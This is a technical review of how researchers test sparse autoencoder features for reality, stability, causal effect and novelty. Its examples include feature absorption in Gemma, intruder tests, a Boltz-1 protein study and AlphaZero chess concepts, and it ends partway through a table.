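A dictionary can use several features for a concept that the model represents as one thing. This is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found three base64 features that correspond to a single feature in their smaller dictionary of 512 features. Splitting is harmless when the resulting features have obvious meanings, but one of these three at first seemed to follow no rule.

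Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B for words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement.

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The word "snake" produces the activation p, and "short" produces p + c. A sensible dictionary would have one feature for each direction. On "short", both features would have a strength of 1, so the reconstruction would be exact and the penalty would be 2λ.

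Now suppose the "short" feature's direction changes to (p + c)/√2. At a strength of √2, this feature reconstructs "short" by itself, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The S feature must then stay off on "short". With encoder weights p − c, it scores 1 on "snake" but 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The reconstruction is still exact and the loss is lower. TopK creates a similar incentive because one feature takes up fewer of the k places than two.

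Someone who reads the S feature's examples will find exceptions that no spelling rule explains. The "short" feature also carries spelling information that is missing from its label. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE was not enough to solve the problem.

When the concept has a name, a researcher can detect absorption by training a linear probe on the raw activations. The probe will pick out the cases that the feature misses, and another feature will be active on them. An unmatched feature has no label for training a probe, but the researcher can look for other features that cover the cases it misses and check whether the combined examples are easier to describe. Training a smaller dictionary can also rejoin a concept that feature splitting has divided.

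Features can also look mixed because they interfere with one another. Suppose two features' directions have a dot product of 0.3, and the encoder uses the same directions without offsets. When the second feature has a strength of 10, it adds 3 to the first one's score, even if the first one's own pattern is absent. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure such interactions with the formula

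I = ρ × π × M

Here ρ is the dot product of the two directions, π is how often the features are active together, and M is the average product of their strengths when they are. With ρ = 0.3, I is 0.015 both for a pair that is active together on one token in 1,000 with M = 50 and for a pair that is active together on one token in ten with M = 0.5. The rare pair could produce a few strong examples that are hard to interpret, and the frequent pair could produce many weak ones. In both cases, the puzzling activity should disappear when the researcher subtracts the other feature's contribution from the activation.

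In experiments on Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that SAEs with tightly constrained encoders reduced the overlap among features that are active together, while SAEs with more flexible encoders left some of it, so the amount of mixing depends partly on the SAE's design. Claflin, an independent researcher, hypothesizes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs leave polysemantic features even when they reconstruct well, because networks also store information about how features combine.

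Finally, part of a concept may be missing from the dictionary. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He noted that an SAE could miss half of the model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Even a small increase can matter, because the same increase is worse when the loss starts lower. For example, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

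The error, meaning the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct, is partly predictable rather than just random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2024) used a linear function of the original activation to predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. So if a feature only partly follows a pattern, the rest of the pattern may be in the error. A researcher can test this by checking whether a classifier predicts the pattern better when given both the features and the error than when given the features alone.

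### Features that serve an internal computation

Some features track the state of the model's own computation rather than the subject of the text. Dense features are the best-studied case. They are active on a large share of tokens, often more than one in ten, and the passages that activate them share no topic. Many researchers suspected they were an artifact of training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense features regardless of the model. They removed the directions that dense features occupied from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned few dense features, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model. Many of the original ones came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, as expected if each pair represents a quantity that can be positive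 or negative, because the strength of an SAE feature can't go below zero.

Several of these features had identifiable functions. Some tracked position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, and others adjusted how confident the model was in its next prediction. Researchers can find these patterns quickly by comparing a feature's strength with token position or the spread of the model's predictions, but not by searching for a shared subject. An artifact of the dictionary should have no such relationship and no consistent effect on the output.

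*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a more complete example from a small network that had learned addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from 0 after reaching 112. The network represented each number as a position on each of several circles. On one circle, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round 14 times, so a direction that points at the position of 0 responds most to numbers about 8.07 apart. These start as multiples of 8 (0, 8, 16, 24) but later include 65, 73 and 81.

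That list looks like multiples of eight with mistakes. It makes sense once one knows that the network adds angles, using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w sets how fast they go round the circle. Removing any of the five main frequencies made the network worse, while removing all the others did no harm. The directions were real and useful, and they represented school trigonometry, which was a surprising way for a network to add.

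Entropy can look polysemantic for a similar reason. In a discussion under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the author notes that we derive entropy to model the environment rather than observe it there.

### Quirks of the data

A feature can predict a label well because of how people collected the data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that seemed to recognise horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in the corner, and the classifier relied on it. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture a horse.

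A feature for that tag would puzzle anyone who compared only the horses, because it would be active on some and not on others, regardless of breed, pose or background. Medical images contain similar shortcuts, such as marks specific to one hospital.

If a feature tracks a quirk of the dataset, adding or removing that quirk, with everything else unchanged, should switch the feature on or off. The feature should also lose its predictive value on data that someone else collected in a different way. Testing on held-out examples from the same collection isn't enough, because they have the same quirk.

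### Predictive patterns that people do not perceive

Other patterns are predictive but too faint for people to notice. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than some baseline in pictures of dogs and 0.01 darker in pictures of cats, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.5. One pixel identifies the animal only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so whether it is above or below the baseline identifies the animal 97.7% of the time. Nobody would see this pattern, and darkening every pixel in a typical dog picture by 0.02 would make it count as a cat by this measure.

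Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers rely on patterns of this kind. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change that makes a network give the wrong answer. They define features as functions f of an input x, with the correct label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is useful if

E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after the worst small change δ to each input:

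E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Features that meet the first condition but not the second are useful and non-robust.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that image classifiers learn features that help predict the correct class but mean nothing to people. To show this, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that an existing classifier took it for another class, then labelled it as that class. The new data looked mislabelled to a person, who might see a picture of a dog with the label "cat". The researchers trained a new network on this data and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time.

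In a stricter version, all images in a class received the label of the next class, so a network that relied on what people can see would choose the wrong class in the test. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The tiny changes therefore carried information about real images.

This is strong evidence for predictive patterns that people overlook, but it does not cover all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes some that fooled a network, but training a new network on them did not help it classify ordinary images. People also do not overlook adversarial changes entirely. *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) reports that very small changes shifted people's choices slightly in the same direction as the network's.

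It is harder to tell whether the patterns belong to the objects or to the way networks process pictures of them. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) compares the patterns to lens flare. Flare results from light interacting with the camera. It isn't an object in the scene, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner argues that researchers need a similar understanding of networks before they decide whether to discard such features or learn from them.

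Later evidence suggests that at least some non-robust features are closer to artefacts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that those which worked well for supervised classifiers were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images. A pattern that is a real property of the objects should be useful to more than one kind of network, and should remain useful when the camera or dataset changes.

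### Before calling a feature a new concept

The first explanation to consider is chance, because a dictionary contains so many features. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. If a researcher tests 16,384 features against some outcome at the usual 5% level, about 819 will pass even if none is related to it. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. For a feature, these should include a network with random weights.

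The researcher should then retrain the dictionary from a different initialization to see whether the feature reappears. Training an SAE of another size or type may also help, because it may rejoin a concept that the first one split across several features. Other features that are active where this one is unexpectedly silent may explain the exceptions. The feature's strength may also track something simple inside the model, such as position or confidence. If none of this explains the feature, the researcher should test it on independently collected data, which lacks the quirks of the original dataset.

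A feature that passes these checks is probably real, and it may be useful if it predicts something people care about, but it isn't necessarily new. Specialists may know the pattern under a name the researcher has never heard, so they need to examine the feature along with its examples, counterexamples and effects. Researchers who claim a feature is new should therefore say which specialists and databases they consulted.

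## Testing a feature without naming it

Researchers can test a feature before anyone has named it. They can check whether the inputs that activate it have something in common, whether it reappears when they retrain the dictionary, whether changing it changes the model's output, and whether it helps predict an outcome. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

| Test | What a pass supports | Main risk |
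|---|---|---|
| Intruder test | The feature's examples share a pattern that the judge recognises | The judge relies on an easier cue |
| Cross-seed stability | The feature does not depend on one training run | Rare or specific features fail |
| Intervention | The feature's direction can affect the model's output | The edit misses the place where the model uses the information |
| Prediction on held-out data | The feature is useful for a task | The baseline is weak, or the feature is the luckiest of thousands |

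A feature for Arabic script could pass all four, so none of them shows that a feature is new to people. (Schut and colleagues used a separate novelty score for their chess concepts.)

### The intruder test

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, set out the test for SAE features in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They adapted it from studies of topic models, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong. Each trial has four steps:

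1. Sort the feature's activating examples by strength into ten groups, and pick one group at random.
2. Draw four snippets of 32 tokens from that group, and mark the tokens on which the feature is active.
3. Add a snippet that activates some other feature but not this one, and mark random tokens in it.
4. Show the judge all five snippets and ask which is the odd one out.

The feature's score is the share of trials that the judge gets right, and guessing gives 1 in 5 on average. The number of trials matters a lot for individual features, because a judge who guesses will get at least 4 out of 10 right about 12% of the time, but at least 12 out of 24 right only about 0.1% of the time.

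The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of the small language model SmolLM2 and compared their scores with those of language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the features much as theirs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. On a set of 40 features, with only three to five trials each, the two researchers' scores correlated with each other at 0.87, and Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time and agreed less well with people. A method that needs less computation, which measures how close together a feature's examples lie in a text-embedding model, correlated with the human scores at only 0.48.

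People mostly scored the features higher than the language models did. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news because it suggests that the models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. For unmatched features, it is also a limitation, because a judge that agrees with people will tend to reject any regularity they don't perceive, such as the faint difference in brightness between dog and cat pictures in the earlier example. A low score therefore doesn't show that the examples have nothing in common.

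A high score may also reflect a broader pattern than the one the feature responds to. Bricken and colleagues' three base64 features would probably all score well, because encoded strings look alike next to ordinary text, but the judge could pick out the intruder without noticing how the three features differ. A test for the more specific pattern would need another base64 string as the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose also tried intruders that activated the feature at a different strength from the other snippets. When four snippets came from the strongest group and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. So weak and strong examples of the same feature often differ noticeably, and a researcher should test both.

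### Cross-seed stability

An SAE starts from random weights. If a feature reflects something in the model, a second SAE with a different random start (a different seed) should find it again. The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers match them by direction, using the cosine of the angle between two directions d and d′:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ × ‖d′‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96. In a space with 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.07 of zero, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

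Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

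By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in just one. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

Many of the features that did not reappear were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. So a single dictionary can lack interpretable features that another run would find.

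Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, turned stability into a score for each feature. They trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, took one as a reference, and estimated the chance that each of its features reappears:

p = (number of other dictionaries with a match) / 95

About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Explanations of unstable features mentioned word fragments more often than explanations of stable features did (38.9% against 11.3%).

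Stability also distinguished a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. This is an advantage over explanation scores, which could still be high for a random network in Heap and colleagues' tests.

An unstable feature may still be part of something stable. Suppose a model uses a plane of directions, like the one containing the circle for days of the week. One SAE might cover the plane with three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so no features match even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

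Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where 80 unrelated features reappeared almost every time, but 20 features that shared a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one dictionary occupied much the same region of activation space as those of another. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature, but the results are a good reason to compare groups of features before dismissing one that fails to reappear.

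Too little training data can also make features unstable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma-2-2B dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, while reconstruction and probing scores barely changed. Good benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that individual features would reappear in another dictionary. More data helps only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

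Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found more optimistic evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, a study of two models that turn texts into embeddings. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. Their theory is that a dictionary recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. Consistent with this, common features were more likely to persist. If the theory is right, a rare feature can be real and still be missing from most dictionaries of a given size.

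### Changing the feature inside the model

A feature can be coherent and stable without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change the activation x while the model is running. They can amplify a feature by adding its direction v:

x′ = x + α × m × v

Here m is a typical or maximum strength of the feature, and α scales the change. To remove the feature, researchers subtract its contribution or hold it at its average value. They then compare the output with the output after an equally large change in a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction will affect the output.

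*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. Boltz-1 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. Parts of a protein can form a spiral (helix) or a stretched-out strand, and the rest is called coil. The researchers used labelled proteins to find a direction in the model's activations for each of the three, then added each direction to the activations for 97 other proteins.

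Compared with adding a random direction, adding the helix direction raised the share of helix in the predicted structures by 3.9 percentage points, and adding the coil direction raised the share of coil by 6.1. The strand direction identified strands well, with an F1 of 0.78, but adding it turned some helix into coil instead of producing more strands. The share of strand did not rise by more than 0.3 points in any of the 13 layers the researchers tried.

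So a direction can carry accurate information without controlling the output, at least at the places Jedryszek and colleagues edited. They suggest this is because strands form by pairing with other strands, and Boltz-1 keeps information about pairs of positions in a separate representation that their edit could not reach. They have not yet tested this by editing that representation, but the possibility shows why a failed intervention is only evidence about the place where someone intervened.

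Removing a direction that the model uses may have little effect, because other directions may carry the same information. Taking out the helix or coil direction changed the share of that structure by at most 0.4 points, but after a similar removal the researchers could still recover the labels with a more flexible classifier. They conclude that the experiment leaves open whether the model needs these directions.

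These directions have names, so the researchers knew which change to look for. For an unmatched feature, a researcher can measure how much the output changes overall. One such measure comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They take the k most likely next tokens, with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, and compute

C = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

before and after amplifying a feature. If the two most likely tokens start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and end with 0.8 and 0.1, C goes from 0.86 to 1.26. A large change in either direction marks the feature as influential. The measure can miss effects, however. If a feature merely swapped the probabilities of the top two tokens, the model would prefer a different word but C would stay the same.

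### Are interpretable features more useful?

Researchers could safely ignore features they cannot interpret if the interpretable ones were also the most useful. Wang and colleagues tested a related question, whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering, using 90 SAEs for three language models. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well explanations predicted where its features were active. They scored its usefulness for steering by how well amplifying its features made the model write about the intended concept while remaining fluent and following instructions.

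They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which, if there are no ties, is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The result was about 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. The relationship was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. Among those with more than 500, it was slightly negative, though not reliably so.

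When Wang and colleagues chose features by their effect on C, steering improved by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, and its relationship with interpretability disappeared.

This is good evidence against using interpretability as a proxy for usefulness. It doesn't show that unmatched features are good for steering, because the steering score requires a description of the concept that the text should contain, so a feature without one can't be scored. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, and individual features may behave differently.

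### Predicting an outcome

A feature can be useful for prediction even if nobody can describe it. To test this, researchers need labels for the outcome, such as each butterfly's subspecies, but they don't need a label for the feature.

Kantamneni and colleagues chose the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative training examples, as in sparse probing. They then trained a classifier on these features and measured its AUC on new data. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

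The new data are essential because, as the dead salmon showed, when researchers make many comparisons, some will succeed by chance. If a researcher tests 16,384 unrelated features on 100 examples, half of them positive, the best-scoring feature will be right about 70% of the time on those examples, but only 50% of the time on new ones. The same problem arises if someone tries many SAEs and reports the one with the best test result.

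Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers gave no consistent gain over their baselines, even in settings where the selection procedure chose them for up to 40 of the 113 tasks. Jedryszek and colleagues found something similar in Boltz-1. A classifier trained directly on the activations identified helices with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single SAE feature, and the gap was larger for strands (0.82 compared with 0.51). A classifier that used all the SAE features recovered about 97% of the performance, so the features together held most of the information, but no single feature held it all.

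A classifier that sees the whole activation is the right baseline for deciding whether a task needs an SAE. It is less helpful for deciding whether a particular feature is interesting, because it already has access to the information in that feature. For that question, a researcher could start with the variables that specialists already use and see how much the feature adds:

gain = AUC(known variables + feature) − AUC(known variables)

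For the butterflies, the known variables would be the wing traits that biologists use to tell the subspecies apart. A clear gain on new images would mean the feature carries information those traits lack. That information could still come from a quirk of the photographs, so the new images should come from another collection.

### Comparisons with random dictionaries

A feature's score means little if a random feature would get the same one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs while preventing part of each from learning freely. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

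| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are less damaging than they look, because the soft-frozen version, which accounts for most of the close matches, is not very random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction that training favours. When the decoder was completely fixed, the SAEs did clearly worse at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62) and explained much less of the variance (0.58). Yet at one setting they detected concepts as well as fully trained SAEs did, with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with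 a concept by chance.

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, and rare ones are the most likely to be missing.

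Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the usual evaluations, not as a reason to reject SAEs. A cross-seed stability test would easily detect a dictionary with a fixed random decoder, because independent random directions in 2,304 dimensions almost never have a cosine near 0.7. However, instability alone may not justify discarding a feature before examining it further.

### Coherence, description and prediction in Boltz-1

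Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tried such a filter and checked what it would discard. They separated three questions that researchers often treat as one: whether a feature's examples are coherent, whether someone can describe them, and whether the description correctly predicts where the feature is active. They studied 141 features that were active fairly rarely, out of the 2,048 in their dictionary for a middle layer of Boltz-1.

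The researchers began with the intruder test. Each example was a stretch of 33 amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, with highlights where the feature was active. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at first scored only 17% on 20 features known to detect single amino acids, no better than guessing. The cause was a 16-token limit on its answers, combined with software that often misread them. With a limit of 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without these known features as a control, they could easily have concluded that the whole dictionary was meaningless.

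The highlights could also have revealed the answer, as the ninth token did in the fuzzing tests that Chen studied. Real examples are centred on the point of strongest activity, so if the intruder's highlights are placed at random, a rule that picks the example with no highlight in the centre is right 80% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook copied the intruder's highlights from a real example of the same feature, and the rule then did no better than chance.

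The researchers counted a feature as passing the intruder test if the judge was right in at least half of the feature's trials, and 17 of the 141 features passed. They then compared this result with cross-seed stability, measured as a feature's average cosine with its matches in two other dictionaries. Nine of the 17 features with a stability of at least 0.5 passed (53%), compared with eight of the 124 less stable features (6.5%). Testing only the stable features would have cut the number judged for each one that passed from 8.3 to 1.9, but it would have missed eight of the 17 features that passed. It would also have required two more dictionaries, which would probably have cost more than the $28.76 the researchers spent on judging all 141 features.

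#### The judge preferred the most familiar property

Jedryszek and Crook wrote a rule that picked the intruder based only on which amino acids were highlighted. It was right in 36% of trials, slightly more often than the judge (34%). Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

In 150 trials, the intruder and the real examples had the same most common highlighted amino acid, so the judge had to tell them apart some other way. It was right in only 15% of these trials. The prompt probably made the problem worse with its instruction to consider the simplest explanation first, that the highlights all fell on the same amino acid.

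The kind of amino acid is a legitimate pattern, but also the most familiar one in the data. A feature active on histidine only where histidine binds zinc could pass because of the histidine alone, while a feature active on many different amino acids in the same unusual structural setting would probably fail. The test would therefore tend to reject the features that nobody has a name for. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acids as the real examples, so that the judge would have to look at the context.

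#### Testing the descriptions

A separate request to Claude produced a one-sentence description of each feature. Jedryszek and Crook divided each description into a claim about the amino acid and, where there was one, a claim about its context. For a feature that supposedly detects zinc binding by histidine and cysteine, they computed

enrichment = (share of the feature's active histidines and cysteines that bind zinc) / (share of all histidines and cysteines that bind zinc)

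A value clearly above 1 supports the claim about zinc. The comparison uses only histidines and cysteines because those are the amino acids named in the description. If it used all amino acids, a feature would appear to detect zinc binding even if it only detected histidine.

All the claims about amino acids held, which is unsurprising because Claude had seen the highlights. The claims about context held in 11 of the 16 cases that the researchers could test. Two of the five failures rested on too few examples to be conclusive. Another described a feature as detecting the amino acid proline at structural boundaries, but the feature was active on 86.5% of all prolines, and these were no more likely than other prolines to be at a boundary. A coherent feature can therefore have a plausible description that is half wrong.

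The most specific success was a feature for a histidine in the HRD motif, a short sequence in the catalytic part of enzymes called kinases. The feature was active on nine of the 23 such motifs in the data, and the motif was 114 times more common among the histidines that activated it than among histidines in general. Four other features were enriched 6- to 13-fold for zinc binding.

#### The stability filter discarded the best finds

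All five features had stability between 0.21 and 0.41, so the filter would have discarded them. One of the zinc features also narrowly failed the intruder test, scoring 0.42, although the annotations supported its description.

This is probably because different training runs learn the same broad detectors but different narrow ones. The layer had several detectors for each of 18 amino acids. The one that covered the largest share of its amino acid was always stable, but only 29 of the other 78 were. Jedryszek and Crook also checked whether the five features belonged to a region that the dictionaries shared, as Gerasimov and colleagues' work would suggest. They found no sign of this, though five features are too few to rule it out more generally.

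Stability is therefore a sensible way to decide which features to examine first, but instability is a poor reason to discard one. The narrow features are often more informative for biology and could easily include a new discovery.

A simpler filter did at least as well and needed only one dictionary. It kept only features for which at least half of the active positions had the same amino acid. Of the 25 features it kept, 14 passed the intruder test. But the researchers thought of this filter after seeing the results, and it selects for a property the judge already favored. It needs to be tested on other features, with a judge that uses context.

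#### What the annotations could not settle

The study did not test whether Boltz-1 uses any of these features. The enrichments show that a feature's activity correlates with zinc binding or the HRD motif, but the model might not use the feature when predicting a structure, just as it seemed not to use the strand direction. Testing this would require changing the features and measuring the effect on the predicted structures.

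The researchers could check the descriptions because the features matched known biology, such as zinc-binding sites and the HRD motif. Even for familiar properties, annotations can be badly incomplete. In the companion study, the same activations predicted helices with an F1 of 0.85 when every position had a label, but only 0.41 against the annotations in the protein database SwissProt. About 90% of the apparent false positives were really helices. Some descriptions also mentioned cell membranes, but the researchers didn't score those claims because the data had no membrane annotations. Testing a claim about a context that no database records would require new labels or a laboratory experiment.

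## Teaching and naming concepts that humans lack

A researcher who cannot describe a concept may still be able to teach it. People learn many things from examples, and a teacher can test them on new examples without giving a definition. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero's chess concepts and four of the best players in the world. (Pathologists have learned a machine-found feature in a similar way.)

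*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task and leaves out irrelevant information. The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, and fitted each direction separately by comparing moves that AlphaZero preferred with moves that it rejected. They did not use an SAE, so the study is not evidence that SAEs find new concepts, although a researcher could test an SAE feature in much the same way.

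### Finding candidate concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a network, which proposes moves and estimates who is winning, with a tree search, which explores sequences of moves before choosing one. For any position, the search produces a chosen line of play and several rejected lines that it rated lower. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explained the preference. They looked for a direction v along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

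minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising the sum favours a sparse vector, meaning one with few non-zero entries, just as the L1 penalty does for feature strengths in an SAE. (A vector of zeros satisfies the conditions as written, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap.)

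Suppose a layer has three neurons and each line is two moves long. The chosen line gives the activations (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1), and the rejected line gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1). The direction (1, 0, 0) works because the chosen line scores higher at both steps, 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1. The direction (0, 1, 0) fails at the second step, where the chosen line scores 1 against 2.

When the chosen line avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues ignored pairs of lines with similar ratings, since AlphaZero's choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branch off from later points in the chosen line. Each branch adds conditions that v must meet, which makes v less likely to mix unrelated things.

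To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They chose which layers to search by running positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counting how many independent directions each set's activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. In layer 23, they spanned 6,771 and 6,544. The board positions themselves showed no such difference (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's games were not simply more varied as input. This is a reasonable hint about where to look, but counting directions gives equal weight to important ones and ones that barely matter.

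### Can another network learn the concept?

Many of the resulting vectors described something familiar, or something that applied to a single position. The first filter was teachability, which Schut and colleagues measured by teaching the concept to a weaker network:

1. Find positions, called prototypes, where the concept's direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. Divide them at random into a training set and a test set.
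2. Choose as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student to match the final version's move probabilities on the training prototypes.
4. Measure how often the two agree on the test prototypes.

Control students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved significantly less. In the examples Schut and colleagues plot, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of ordinary self-play.

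Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. So the prototypes may partly be good lessons in chess generally, not only in one concept. Still, picking out unusually instructive positions makes a direction more interesting.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The journal version links that figure to the rule for choosing a student, so it does not mean that Schut and colleagues tried and failed to teach all of these concepts.

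### Measuring novelty

The second filter asks whether a concept belongs more to AlphaZero's games than to human ones. Schut and colleagues took the activations from each set of games and found a list of perpendicular directions that summarise them. They then rebuilt the concept vector v from the first k directions in each list and compared the errors:

novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

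The hᵢ are directions from human games, the aᵢ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the best-fitting weights. A positive score means the AlphaZero directions reconstruct the concept better than the human ones do. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k tested.

For example, suppose the first two directions from human games are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first two from AlphaZero's games are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Two candidate concepts would get these scores:

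| Concept vector | k | Error with human directions | Error with AlphaZero's directions | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
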